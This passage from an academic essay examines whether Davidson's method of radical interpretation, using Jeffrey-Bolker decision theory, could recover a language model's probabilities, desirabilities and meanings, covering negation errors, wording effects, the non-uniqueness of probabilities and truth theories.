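English readers already know what "not" means, and the model learned the word from the same writing that people produce and read, which is good reason to give it the ordinary meaning. The test can then be used to check the ranking. If a sentence and its negation both rank above T, either the model has made a mistake or the question has failed to elicit a preference.

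The other answer treats the ordinary meaning of "not" as a hypothesis to test. Davidson's interpreter cannot assume that a familiar word has its familiar meaning, and a model trained on English might still use "not" differently when it compares outcomes. On this view, if "not" fails the test, that is a reason to look for another phrase that behaves as a negation.

The two answers may lead to different responses to a failure, but we can't choose between them from a single failure, just as we couldn't tell what the learner of English meant by "cow" from one remark about a bull. If a model means something different by a word, its errors should follow a regular pattern across many sentences. Studies of negation in models have mostly found irregular errors, which favours the first answer.

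Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They expressed the negation with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". When a model had answered the first question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71 per cent of cases. The figure was 52 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The questions are odd, and a reader might reasonably take the "not" for a slip. But models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it. That would be a problem for Davidson's method if it also happened in preference rankings, because negations would go wrong most often where the model's beliefs were firmest, and the errors in the calculated probabilities would not average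 out.

The word "not" does have an effect inside the models. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six fairly small open-weight models on statements to complete, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a…". Given two possible answers, the models favoured the right one in 45 to 58 per cent of negated prompts, which is close to chance, and in more than 90 per cent of positive ones. Yet in at least 95 per cent of cases, adding the negation moved the likelihoods towards the right answer. Later stages of the calculation promoted words that commonly go with the negated one, such as "frog" with "amphibian". When the researchers blocked some of those stages, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69 per cent. The models' "not" therefore looks much more like an ordinary "not" that other associations can outweigh than like a word with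 another meaning.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that models' accuracy on the same content differs greatly depending on whether a prefix or the word "not" expresses the negation, so "improbable" and "not probable" may not be interchangeable in a test. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measures how far the probabilities that a model gives to a statement and its negation are from adding up to 1. For Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the discrepancy was 0.29 when the researchers read the probabilities from the likelihood of the model's first word, and 0.12 when the model wrote them out. For Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly, it was 0.06.

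None of these studies asked which of two sentences a model would rather have true, and a forced choice between short descriptions may be easier than a question about what is not a capital. But small errors can greatly change the calculated probabilities. Suppose s has a desirability of 6 and not-s of −2, so that the probability of s is 0.25. If the model partly overlooks the "not", it might rank not-s as if its desirability were four fifths its own and one fifth that of s, which gives 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 6 = −0.4. The formula then gives s a probability of 0.4/6.4, or about 0.06. Since not-s still ranks below T, the test for "not both" would not detect the error. If the share from s were two fifths instead, not-s would rise to 1.2, above T, and the calculated probability would be −0.25.

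### Equivalent sentences and the wording effect

Once the interpreter has identified "not both" (◦), he finds the other logical words by looking for sentences that rank equally. If "~s" ranks equally with "s ◦ s" for every sentence s, Davidson takes "~" to mean "not". This step requires logically equivalent sentences to be equally desirable, which would also let the interpreter replace a clumsy sentence containing several negations with a shorter one.

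Davidson knew from his own early work that people do not always meet such requirements. In the 1950s he ran experiments on choice at Stanford with Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel. Harnay and Rème (2017), in *Davidson: Decision and Interpretation*, trace his later theory to difficulties with this research, particularly what the psychologist Ward Edwards called the "wording effect". Edwards offered people bets on a coin, such as winning two dollars on heads and losing one on tails. He then described the same bet with the loss first, to see whether their choices changed. At Stanford, the experimenters marked dice with nonsense syllables so that no side would appeal to anyone, but some subjects became attached to a syllable that had come up three times running. The team changed dice after every throw and put off paying the winnings.

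By 1974 Davidson was asking how an experimenter can know what a subject takes the description of a bet to mean. If the subject's preference changes when the bet is reworded, the preference may be inconsistent, or the two descriptions may have given the subject different information. For example, a doctor who says an operation has a "40 per cent chance of not succeeding", rather than a 60 per cent chance of succeeding, may be hinting that she advises against it.

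Models can show the same effect. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, gave seven models 240 decisions about medicine, money, careers and legal claims, and stated each probability either as a chance of success or as the matching chance of not succeeding. The recommendation changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4 per cent of cases, but switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63 per cent. Rewording might therefore leave very good and very bad sentences in order while shifting those close to neutral, where the interpreter looks for ties. In a smaller experiment with three of the models, putting the probability into one standard form reduced the changes from 34 to 7 per cent.

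Wang and Zhang's *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger effect in a voting game given to 82 models. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B survive only if enough others also choose B. The models chose B 4.3 per cent of the time when the prompt began with the fact that A is safe, and 68.8 per cent of the time when it described what happens if most people choose A or most choose B. The second version leaves the reader to infer that A is always safe, and it may also make a model expect more people to choose B, which would be a good reason to choose it. Seeing that the two versions are equivalent also requires reasoning about majorities. Davidson's condition covers only sentences that are equivalent because of words like "not" and "and", so this result does not violate it. In Trhlik and colleagues' comparison of countries, plain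 rewording affected only a small minority of choices.

Models may have learned some of their sensitivity to wording from people's judgments. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that annotators rated three pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same thing in different words. About one annotator in six gave the two versions ratings more than 30 points apart. A model trained on such ratings could learn to treat equivalent requests differently.

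Davidson dealt with the wording effect by making the interpretation of the words part of the theory. But an interpreter who explains every difference between equivalent sentences as a difference in meaning will never find an inconsistency, and will have no fixed "not" or "or" to calculate with. If he insists on the logical meanings, he has to treat some differences as error. With a model, he can at least measure the effect by writing each negation in several ways and calculating the probability from each. If s has a desirability of 6, and "it does not succeed" has −2 while "it is false that it succeeds" has −1, the first wording gives s a probability of 0.25 and the second gives 0.14. Until he has a reason to trust one wording more, he should report the range.

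## Why one ranking fits many pairs of probabilities and desirabilities

Suppose the interpreter has identified "not", "and" and "or", every wording gives the same results, and the speaker's ranking meets all of Bolker's conditions. He still cannot tell how probable she thinks it is that the drug trial will succeed. By Bolker's theorem, some pair of probabilities and desirabilities fits her ranking, but many other pairs fit it just as well, and they can differ in which of two sentences is more probable for her.

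### A change that alters no preference

Start with any pair that fits, with des(T) = 0. Choose a positive number a and any number c, and replace each desirability and probability with

des′ = a·des / (c·des + 1) and P′ = P·(c·des + 1).

The new pair fits the same ranking as long as c·des + 1 is positive for every sentence. Mathematicians call this change a fractional linear transformation. Rabinowicz's general form has four adjustable numbers, but keeping T's probability at 1 and its desirability at 0 fixes two of them. Of the other two, a only changes the unit of desirability, but c is a problem because it changes the probabilities.

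Here is the drug trial again, with a = 1 and c = 0.1.

| Sentence | P | des | P′ | des′ | P·des = P′·des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ("it succeeds") | 0.25 | 6 | 0.40 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| A or B | 0.55 | 1.64 | 0.64 | 1.41 | 0.9 |
| C or B | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.6 |
| T | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A ("it is delayed") | 0.30 | −2 | 0.24 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| C ("it fails") | 0.45 | −2 | 0.36 | −2.5 | −0.9 |
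| A or C | 0.75 | −2 | 0.60 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

Success is less probable than delay in the first pair, but more probable than either delay or failure in the second. Yet both pairs give the same ranking of the sentences, including the three-way tie at the bottom. The two pairs describe different people. One thinks the trial will probably not succeed and would be overjoyed if it did, while the other is more hopeful and would be less elated. They would still always agree on which of any two of these sentences they would rather have true.

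This works because P·des, shown in the last column, adds up for incompatible sentences just as probability does. For example, −0.6 for A and 1.5 for B make 0.9 for "A or B". The new probability, P′, is P plus c times P·des, so it adds up as well. The new desirability, des′, is a·P·des divided by P′. Since both of these quantities add up, des′ obeys the desirability axiom. And des′ is always greater when des is greater, so the sentences keep their order, though the spacing between them can change.

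### What stays the same

Apart from the choice of unit, the product P·des is the same for every pair that fits the ranking. Bolker called this product "value", or discounted desirability, in notes for a 1998 symposium on *The Logic of Decision*. If success has a value of 1.5 and delay has a value of −0.6 under one pair, then under every pair that fits, the value of success is 2.5 times as large as that of delay, with the opposite sign.

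Probability ratios between equally ranked sentences also stay the same, because c·des + 1 is the same for both. Delay is two thirds as probable as failure in both pairs. This is why the interpreter could conclude earlier that A was less probable than C without knowing any desirabilities. Sentences ranked level with T keep their exact probabilities, because for them c·des + 1 equals 1. If the speaker doesn't care how a coin lands and thinks it fair, "the coin lands heads" has a probability of ½ in every pair.

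A comparison between sentences at different levels may change with the value of c, so the interpreter can trust it only if it holds for every permitted value.

### How far the probabilities can move

A sentence's new probability would be negative if c·des + 1 were negative, so the most and least desirable sentences set the limits on c. In the drug trial, the best sentence has a desirability of 6, so c must be greater than −1/6. The worst has a desirability of −2, so c must be less than ½. The new probability of success is 0.25 × (1 + 6c), which approaches 0 as c approaches −1/6 and 1 as c approaches ½. The ranking is therefore compatible with any probability of success strictly between 0 and 1. Adding coin tosses to the list would not narrow this range, because it would not change the highest and lowest desirabilities.

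Adding more extreme sentences to the ranking narrows the range of probabilities that fit it. Suppose the speaker's ranking also includes a peace treaty with a desirability of 60 and a famine with a desirability of −60. Then c must lie between −1/60 and 1/60, and the probability of success between 0.225 and 0.275. An experimenter who wants to learn what a model believes about a drug trial should therefore include some sentences that matter to it far more than the trial does.

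If desirabilities had no upper and no lower limit, only c = 0 would be possible, and the probabilities would be unique. Both limits must be missing, because if desirabilities had no upper limit but never fell below −2, c could still be 0.1, and every new desirability would then be less than 10. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, argues that rational preferences should not be unbounded, because of the St Petersburg paradox. In its simplest version, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is worth 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, so a person with such values should give up any ordinary good for one play. Whether or not that argument succeeds, a finite list always has a best and a worst sentence, so no experiment can rule out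 every value of c except 0.

### Davidson's welcome for the looseness

Davidson knew that Jeffrey's theory leaves this freedom and thought it "conceptually and practically appropriate". An interpreter can change the desirabilities he attributes to someone if he adjusts the probabilities to match. Davidson thought an interpreter can likewise change the meanings he attributes to her words if he adjusts the beliefs he attributes to her. Davidson already accepted some indeterminacy in interpretation, so he was content to find it in decision theory as well.

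His comparison with grams and ounces does not fit this case, because changing c can reverse which of two events the speaker expects more, whereas converting grams to ounces never changes which of two parcels is heavier. If she says she thinks delay is more likely than success, one of the two pairs in the table describes her wrongly. In his notes, Bolker calls this kind of uniqueness "weird", in contrast to the "classic" kind that fixes every probability.

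The pairs that fit a ranking can also differ in which sentences are evidence for which others, and Davidson's later steps depend on these relations. Rabinowicz reports Isaac Levi's proof that if two sentences are probabilistically independent in one pair that fits, there are infinitely many others in which they are not. Take the woman with the raffle ticket and the bus, and suppose that winning and a punctual bus are independent, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9, and that their values add up when both happen. With c = 0.04, the probability of winning rises to about 0.05 and that of a punctual bus to about 0.97. But the probability of a punctual bus *given* that she wins is only about 0.91, so in this second pair a win is evidence that the bus will be late. No test based on preferences could therefore have picked out the independent sentences that Davidson needed in 1978.

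The result needs an exception for sentences like the one about the coin. If a sentence ranks equal to T, and adding it to another sentence never changes the other's desirability, the two remain independent for every value of c. Such sentences are useful later.

Levi suggested that Davidson could narrow the choice with the principle of charity, since an interpreter also has his own beliefs and values. Rabinowicz objects that the interpreter can't apply charity yet, because he doesn't know that B is about a trial's success and so can't judge whether 0.25 or 0.40 is the more sensible probability for it. In a note, Rabinowicz allows that charity could help later, since an interpreter who reaches implausible meanings may go back and revise his earlier steps, but he doubts that this would identify every independent pair. His objection is sound for a first pass through the steps. With a complete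 ranking, however, the interpreter lacks only the number c, so he could leave it open and keep the whole family of pairs through the later steps until something settles its value.

### More propositions than sentences

So far, at least one pair of probabilities and desirabilities has been guaranteed to fit the speaker's ranking. Bolker's theorem guarantees this only if the ranked items form a complete, atomless algebra. An algebra is atomless if every consistent item has a stronger consistent one, as "it succeeds in May" is stronger than "it succeeds". It is complete if, for any set of items, even an infinite one, it contains an item equivalent to joining them all with "or" and another equivalent to joining them all with "and".

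Rabinowicz points out that no language can be both atomless and complete. If a language has only finitely many sentences that differ in logical strength, some of them will be the strongest there are, so it is not atomless. If it has infinitely many, a counting argument shows that it is not complete. Consider the sentences "the first heads comes on toss 1", "the first heads comes on toss 2", and so on. Completeness requires a separate sentence for every selection of these, such as the even-numbered tosses, the prime-numbered ones, or a selection that follows no rule. There are uncountably many selections, but sentences are finite strings of letters, which can all be listed in a single numbered sequence, so most selections have no corresponding sentence.

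Davidson faces this difficulty and Jeffrey does not, because Davidson ranks sentences, which are strings of letters, while Jeffrey ranks propositions, which are not. Rabinowicz at first calls the project "doomed from the start", but then considers the reply that an approximate version of the theorem might hold for any sufficiently rich language. He thinks this would be far from trivial to prove, and is surprised that Davidson never discussed it.

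One could also suppose that the speaker's sentences are a small part of a complete, atomless algebra, as London and Mohseni do in modeling people with limited powers of thought. In their model, an unbounded agent has probabilities and utilities for everything in the full algebra, while a bounded agent has them only for a coarser part. This is a reasonable model of a speaker, but an interpreter sees only her preferences over the coarse part and can't tell from them whether they would extend consistently to the rest.

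### Testing a finite list

An experimenter with answers from a language model doesn't need the guarantee, because he has a finite list of sentences and can look directly for a pair of probabilities and desirabilities that fits their ranking. Davidson also worked on finite data. In *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, Davidson and Suppes (1956) aimed at a theory closer to real experiments, with axioms that allow probability and utility to be measured separately.

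A theorem like Savage's covers every conceivable comparison. Economists have therefore developed theorems for finite data, which state exactly when some belief and some utility function could have produced the observed choices. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, argues that tests based on these theorems suit language models. If a model passes such a test, no further test of the same answers can show it to be irrational in the sense the theorem defines.

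One test Andrews recommends, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, examines belief and utility together. The model receives a budget and buys claims that each pay a dollar in one state of the world. Suppose a claim on rain costs twice as much as a claim on dry weather, and the model still buys more rain claims. If an extra dollar never becomes worth more to the model as it gets richer, it must think rain at least twice as probable as dry weather. If it then buys more dry claims when both cost the same, it must think rain no more probable than dry weather, so no belief fits both purchases. Such conflicts can be hard to see with more states and purchases, but a computer can find them by linear programming, a fast, standard method for solving systems of inequalities. Andrews found no study that applied this test or a related one to language models.

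The test uses bets at stated prices, so it does not apply directly to a Jeffrey ranking. The corresponding task is to find a probability and a value (probability times desirability, or P·des) for each basic sentence, so that ranking the "or" sentences by their ratio of value to probability gives the right order. These inequalities multiply unknowns together, which makes them harder to solve than Andrews's inequalities, but a computer can search for a solution when there are three or four basic sentences.

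A short list is easy to fit, though. The ranking of the drug trial's seven sentences fits any probabilities that make delay less probable than failure. For example, A, B and C could have probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 and desirabilities of −3, 2 and −3. Delay is then a third as probable as failure, so no value of c connects this pair with the first one. This pair fits only because the list is so short, and the sixteen coin sequences described earlier would rule it out. Adding sentences can narrow this freedom indefinitely, but the freedom to choose c would remain even with unlimited data.

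Andrews has a similar concern about tests that are too easy. In 2023, Chen, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between goods, and its choices scored above 0.997 on a scale where 1 means fully consistent with maximizing some utility. But the experiment used only two goods at a time and fairly few budgets. Andrews suggests that richer problems would be more demanding, and that models can answer many more of them than people can.

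Andrews also stresses that coherence does not select an objective. A model could pass every test with absurd beliefs and terrible aims. Davidson's interpreter cannot tell from coherence whether a model wants the trial to succeed or to fail. Even once the interpreter knows the model's ranking, coherence does not determine the value of c, since every pair in the family is equally coherent. To choose among the pairs, the interpreter needs something besides preferences between ordinary sentences.

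### Adding judgements of probability

Joyce thinks it was a mistake to expect preferences to reveal all of a person's beliefs. Someone with moderate wants can still have a view about whether success is more probable than delay. A Buddhist who has extinguished every desire would rank all sentences equally, but might still think some events unlikely and treat some facts as evidence for others.

His remedy is to add a second ranking, of how confident the person is in each sentence. If the two rankings separately meet certain conditions and also agree with each other, exactly one probability function fits both. A single known probability is enough to fix c:

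c = (known P(s) − P(s)) / (P(s)·des(s)),

where the unmarked figures come from any pair that fits and s is not level with T. If the interpreter starts from the first pair in the table and learns that the speaker gives success a probability of 0.40, c is (0.40 − 0.25)/(0.25 × 6) = 0.1, which gives him the second pair.

Probability comparisons alone can rule out many of the pairs. If she finds success exactly as probable as delay, c must be 1/42, and the probabilities of A, B and C are 2/7, 2/7 and 3/7. Comparisons with coin tosses are more useful, because the probabilities of sentences about coins don't depend on c. If she thinks success more probable than two heads in two tosses but less probable than heads on one toss, its probability is between 0.25 and 0.5. Ten such comparisons, each halving the remaining range, would locate the probability to within a thousandth.

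To use this remedy on a model, the interpreter has to assume that he can detect which of two sentences it finds more probable, and that the same probabilities shape its preferences. He can partly check the second assumption. In the drug trial, the model's preferences imply that failure is more probable than delay, so if it ranks delay as more probable, the two rankings don't reflect the same probabilities. But its preferences don't determine whether success is more probable than delay, and in such cases they can't rule out an incoherent confidence ranking. Joyce shows that a person could be more confident of s than of t, and also more confident of not-s than of not-t, without contradicting her preferences. The interpreter therefore has to test the confidence ranking separately. Andrews describes an experiment by Yamin and colleagues in which the probabilities that models reported did not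 fully explain their decisions, so the second assumption may well fail.

### Adding conditionals

*A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley 2006) still uses only preferences as evidence, but it includes preferences about sentences with "if". An example is "if the coin lands heads, the trial succeeds, and if it lands tails, the trial is delayed", where the speaker thinks the coin is fair and doesn't care how it lands. In Bradley's theory, the desirability of this sentence is the average of the desirabilities of success and delay, weighted by the probabilities of heads and tails. With the first pair in the table, it is ½ × 6 + ½ × (−2) = 2, which places the sentence above "A or B". With the second, it is ½ × 3.75 + ½ × (−2.5) = 0.625, which places it below "C or B". The speaker's ranking of this sentence would therefore rule out at least one of the pairs.

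A sentence with "or" cannot do this. "It lands heads and the trial succeeds, or it lands tails and the trial is delayed" ranks equally with "A or B" in both pairs, because the weights depend on how probable she thinks success and delay are. The conditional's weights are the probabilities of heads and tails. Bradley's conditionals in effect bring back Ramsey's bets, and he credits Ramsey with the idea. Including them makes the probabilities unique, and the desirabilities unique apart from the choice of scale. Bradley's earlier *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals* states the result for preferences between sentences, which is the form Davidson's method needs.

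Bradley's approach requires stronger assumptions. He supposes that a person's degree of belief in "if X, then Y" is the probability of Y given X, a principle known as Adams' Thesis. If a model treats "if it lands heads, the trial succeeds" as meaning only "it lands tails or the trial succeeds", the sentence is just another combination of "not" and "or" and gives no information about c. The interpreter would also have to find the speaker's word for "if", which he could not define from "not both" because Bradley's "if" is not truth-functional.

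A further assumption is that for any two sentences, some extra circumstance would make the first exactly as desirable as the second. If the sentences are "a famine begins" and "you receive a kayak", something added to the famine must make it exactly as desirable as the kayak. Bradley admits that this is a strong condition, though he regards its role as technical. Joyce objects to a similar assumption in Bradley's earlier theorem, but adds that other theories with unique probabilities rely on devices that are no more plausible. A practical worry is that a language model may react to the oddness of a gamble such as a coin deciding a drug trial, the sort of gamble that Jeffrey's theory had made unnecessary.

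### Taking utilities from the noise in choices

The experiments on language models suggest a shortcut. Methods such as the Thurstonian model convert the proportions in a language model's repeated answers into utilities with definite spacing. If T is on the list, an experimenter can set its utility at 0 and put the other utilities directly into Jeffrey's formula.

Suppose the odds of a model's choices grow exponentially with the difference in utility, as in Boltzmann choice, and the model picks B over T 95 per cent of the time and T over not-B 73 per cent of the time. The logarithms of these odds are about 2.9 and 1.0, so the probability of success is 1.0/(2.9 + 1.0), or about 0.25. If the model had picked T over not-B 88 per cent of the time, the probability would have been about 0.40. The ranking is the same in both cases, so only the noise in the model's choices distinguishes the two pairs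 of probabilities and desirabilities. With 20 answers per question, the model would pick T over not-B roughly 15 times in the first case and 18 in the second, a difference too small to be reliable. Making all the model's answers more random in the same proportion would not change the result, because the formula uses only the ratio of the utilities.

This remedy assumes that the noise in a model's choices measures desirability, so that equal differences in desirability produce equal odds everywhere on the scale. Jeffrey's theory doesn't imply this. A model's choices may also vary because a sentence is long or contains a "not" that the model handles badly, and the formula depends on negations and tautologies.

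Tests with "or" would detect some distortions in the utilities from noise. If those utilities were the square roots of the true desirabilities, with the signs kept, the formula would give A, B and C probabilities of about 0.40, 0.37 and 0.47, which add up to 1.24. But if a fractional linear transformation distorted them, the probabilities would add up to exactly 1 and every "or" sentence would fall where it should. The tests therefore can't detect the one kind of distortion that matters for c.

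Lotteries with stated odds could detect it. "A 50 per cent chance that the trial succeeds and a 50 per cent chance that it is delayed" should have a utility of 2 on the first scale and 0.625 on the second. Mazeika and colleagues' results with explicit lotteries are some evidence that noise gives utilities the correct spacing in more capable models. But the comparison works only if the model takes "50 per cent" to mean what the experimenter means by it, which Davidson's interpreter cannot assume.

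## From probabilities to meanings, and how the two become entangled

By this stage the interpreter has probabilities and desirabilities that fit the speaker's ranking, though he may not have settled the value of c. He also knows her words for "not", "and" and "or", so he can tell that "s or not-s" is true whatever s means. But he has not yet interpreted any complete sentence. Davidson's last step takes him from these numbers to a truth theory, a finite set of rules that gives the truth conditions of all her sentences.

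### What a truth theory contains

A toy language with two names might need only these rules:

- "Ada" refers to Ada, and "Bo" refers to Bo.
- "Sleeps" is true of whatever sleeps, and "sings" is true of whatever sings.
- A name followed by "sleeps" or "sings" makes a sentence, which is true if the second word is true of what the name refers to.
- "Not" turns a true sentence into a false one and a false one into a true one, and two sentences joined by "and" are true together if each is true.

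The rules yield results such as "'Ada sleeps and not Bo sings' is true if and only if Ada sleeps and Bo does not sing". Philosophers call these T-sentences, and even this small language has infinitely many of them. To handle sentences such as "everyone sleeps", Tarski added a relation called satisfaction, which holds between an incomplete sentence such as "x sleeps" and the things it is true of.

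Tarski defined truth by assuming that the second half of a T-sentence translates the sentence quoted in the first half. Flaten (2020), in *Toward a formal representation of radical interpretation*, a master's thesis from Amsterdam, explains how Davidson reversed this procedure. Davidson's interpreter cannot assume any translations, so he requires only that the T-sentences be true and hopes to derive an interpretation from them.

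Requiring only that T-sentences be true looks too weak, because "'Snow is cold' is true if and only if fire is hot" is true but gets the meaning wrong. Davidson answers that one T-sentence doesn't give a meaning by itself, and that the interpreter has to judge the whole theory. To produce the bad T-sentence, a theory would need rules on which "snow" refers to fire and "cold" applies to hot things. Those rules would make "That is snow" false when someone says it while pointing at snow. Words such as "that", "I" and "now" are therefore especially useful to the interpreter, because they connect a sentence to a particular object and moment. Because of these words, the interpreter also has to state truth conditions for a speaker at a time.

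### Finding the logical form

The interpreter can find some of this structure without looking at the world. Davidson thinks the sign for identity should be easy to locate. Anyone who believes "Dr Lee is the director" and "Dr Lee is ill" should also believe "The director is ill", and the same holds if any other word replaces "ill". (He sets aside exceptions such as "Ed suspects that Dr Lee is ill".) Similar patterns reveal the words for "all" and "some", and then how sentences divide into names and predicates.

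Davidson describes these patterns in terms of sentences held true, but the interpreter now has probabilities. Rabinowicz notes that holding a sentence true and giving it a high probability follow different rules, which is a problem for counting any sentence above, say, 0.95 as held true. If someone holds two sentences true, she is supposed to hold true the sentence that joins them with "and". But in a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, she may give 0.99 to each sentence of the form "ticket n loses" and 0 to "every ticket loses".

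The interpreter can avoid the difficulty by looking for limits on probabilities. If the speaker gives 0.95 to each of the two sentences about Dr Lee, she must give at least 0.90 to "The director is ill", since the chance that at least one of them is false is at most 0.10. Changing the value of c never makes a possible sentence impossible or an impossible one possible, so the same entailments hold for every pair that fits her ranking.

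### "The coffee is ready"

The interpreter can work out the logical words and the probabilities from the speaker's ranking of sentences, but cannot determine from logical form alone whether a sentence is about coffee or rain. Davidson says that going further requires "some elaboration of the empirical basis of the theory." The interpreter must now attend to the events and objects that cause the speaker's preferences, as well as to the preferences. Davidson mentions these causes earlier in his essay, when he first describes the interpreter's data, but his method does not use them until this point.

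Suppose that for a certain woman, coffee's being ready is worth 4 more than its not being ready. At first she gives "The coffee is ready" a probability of 0.25, so the sentence has a desirability of 3 and its negation −1. Then she sees the pot fill, and her probability rises to 0.99, which changes the desirabilities to 0.04 and −3.96. The sentence's desirability has fallen almost to that of T because the sentence is no longer news to her, and the interpreter can observe this change. If the sentence's desirability regularly changes with the state of the pot, he tentatively adds the matching T-sentence to his theory.

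This part of the method still works when c can vary considerably. If her ranking also contains another sentence with a desirability of 4, then c must lie roughly between −0.25 and 0.25, and the probability of "The coffee is ready" stays above 0.98 throughout that range.

The harder problem is deciding which cause to choose. Before the woman's probability rose, a light came on, steam reached her nose and a pattern of light struck her eyes. Quine would have picked the stimulation of her nerve endings. Davidson picked objects and events that speaker and interpreter can both notice, as Rabinowicz explains. To decide between the coffee and the light on the machine, the interpreter needs a morning when one is present without the other. If the light is on, the pot is empty and she still gives the sentence 0.9, the sentence may mean that the light is on, or she may be making a reasonable mistake.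 The mistake is the better explanation if her other preferences show that she treats the light as strong evidence for the sentence, and if her probability drops sharply when she lifts the lid. Davidson expected evidential relations to help with errors of this kind.

### A simulated interpreter

Flaten tried to model this process on a computer using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows linking events that affect one another's probabilities. In the scenario, an interpreter secretly watches a man on 1,000 mornings. Each morning he looks at a barometer and out of the window, and takes an umbrella if it is raining or the air pressure is low. In his region, low pressure raises the chance of rain from 30 to 60 per cent. The interpreter grew up somewhere that pressure doesn't affect the chance of rain, and she begins by assuming he shares her belief that it doesn't.

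The software found that the interpreter's network did not fit the records. In the first experiment, where its input included the order of events, it left only one replacement, which matched the man's beliefs. Without that order, four networks fitted the same records. Flaten suggests either keeping all four, as Davidson's tolerance for rival interpretations would allow, or preferring those that the interpreter finds least incredible. For instance, she would find it much harder to believe that taking an umbrella affects the rain than that air pressure does.

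In later experiments the man also spoke. He said "It will rain" whenever it was raining, "It probably will rain" when it was dry with low pressure, and "It probably will not rain" when it was dry without low pressure. The software correctly identified these conditions and ignored a coin toss that Flaten had added as a distraction. Flaten concludes that the software derived T-sentences for all three sentences.

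This claim is too strong. "It will rain" is true if rain comes later, whether or not it is raining now. Flaten defends the result by saying that if it is raining now, it will still be raining in five minutes, but that makes the present rain *evidence* that the sentence is true. The software found the circumstances in which the man speaks, but an interpreter also needs to know what he takes as evidence for what in order to work out what he is saying.

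The experiments also made the problem easier. Flaten generated the records in a spreadsheet, with a fixed rule for what the man says in each kind of weather. The records would show a link between pressure and rain whatever he believed, so only his umbrella on dry days is evidence of what he believed. Flaten derived no preference ranking and left theoretical sentences for later work.

### One ranking, three readings

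Theoretical sentences depend most on evidential relations, which the ranking does not fully determine. Let s be "The paper turns red", said of a strip of litmus dipped in a liquid. The interpreter has worked out what s means by watching strips change colour, but he does not yet know what t means. The speaker would welcome having both sentences true and finds every other combination equally disappointing. All three pairs of figures in the table fit her ranking, including the two that come from c = 0.2 and c = −0.2.

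| | c = 0: P | des | c = 0.2: P | des | c = −0.2: P | des |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s and t | 0.25 | 3 | 0.40 | 1.88 | 0.10 | 7.50 |
| s and not-t | 0.25 | −1 | 0.20 | −1.25 | 0.30 | −0.83 |
| not-s and t | 0.25 | −1 | 0.20 | −1.25 | 0.30 | −0.83 |
| neither | 0.25 | −1 | 0.20 | −1.25 | 0.30 | −0.83 |
| P(t) | 0.50 | | 0.60 | | 0.40 | |
| P(t given s) | 0.50 | | 0.67 | | 0.25 | |

With c = 0, red paper doesn't change her probability for t. With c = 0.2, it raises that probability from 0.60 to 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67, and with c = −0.2 it lowers it. Litmus turns red in acid and blue in alkali, so an interpreter who assumes that she knows some chemistry could take t to mean that the liquid is an acid if c = 0.2, that it is an alkali if c = −0.2, or that it came from a particular shop if c = 0. He gets her ranking right in all three cases. Levi proved that independence can disappear,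 and when it does, the interpreter assigns t a different subject matter.

These examples are mild, because c can take any value between −1/3 and 1 in this ranking, and the probability of t given s, which is (1 + 3c)/(2 + 2c), rises from 0 to 1 over that range.

The interpreter cannot settle the matter by letting her see the strip turn red and watching what happens to t. Davidson suggests detecting evidential support from the way a change in one credence accompanies a change in another, but the interpreter sees only a new ranking. If she updates her probabilities in the standard way, all three pairs predict the same new ranking, with t above T and not-t below it, because her new ranking of t and not-t just repeats her old ranking of "s and t" and "s and not-t". He cannot tell whether her probability for t rose, fell or stayed the same.

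Knowing what s means helps him estimate how probable she thinks it is. Suppose she has just seen six of ten similar strips turn red. He might reasonably suppose that she gives s a probability of 0.60, in which case c must be 0.2 and t looks like a sentence about acid. But if she were slightly less impressed by the ten strips and gave s only 0.50, t would have nothing to do with red paper. At 0.40, t would look like a sentence about alkali. An error of 0.2 in his estimate of her probability for s is therefore enough to reverse what he takes her to be saying about the liquid.

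A safer remedy is to add sentences with higher stakes to the ranking. If it also includes the treaty and the famine from the earlier example, with desirabilities of 60 and −60, then c must lie within 1/60 of zero. The probability of t given s then differs from the probability of t by less than 0.01, and the interpreter can safely conclude that s and t are nearly irrelevant to each other. So an interpreter who wants to understand sentences about chemistry may need to rank them alongside high-stakes sentences about other subjects, such as a famine.

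### A false belief or an unusual meaning

Even exact probabilities don't separate what a speaker believes from what she means, which is the problem Quine and Davidson began with. Suppose a speaker gives a probability of only 0.05 to "It is warmer than 20 degrees" in a room at 24 degrees. She may think the room is much colder than it is, or she may be right about the room and mean something else by "20 degrees".

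Observing her in more rooms may not help. If she always feels rooms to be 8 degrees colder than they are, she will accept the sentence only above 28 degrees. She will do the same if she feels temperatures correctly but by "20 degrees" means what we call 28 degrees. Her other sentences about room temperature also fit both readings, provided the interpreter shifts all her numbers by 8.

A sentence that ties temperature to something else can separate the readings. Suppose she is almost certain of "Water freezes at 0 degrees". If she uses the numbers as we do, this belief is true, and she is wrong only about the temperature of rooms. If her numbers are shifted, she believes that water freezes at what we call 8 degrees, so she is wrong about a general law. Under Davidson's principle of charity, that is a worse error than misjudging rooms, so the first reading is better. The second reading would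 be better if she were instead almost certain of "Water freezes at −8 degrees".

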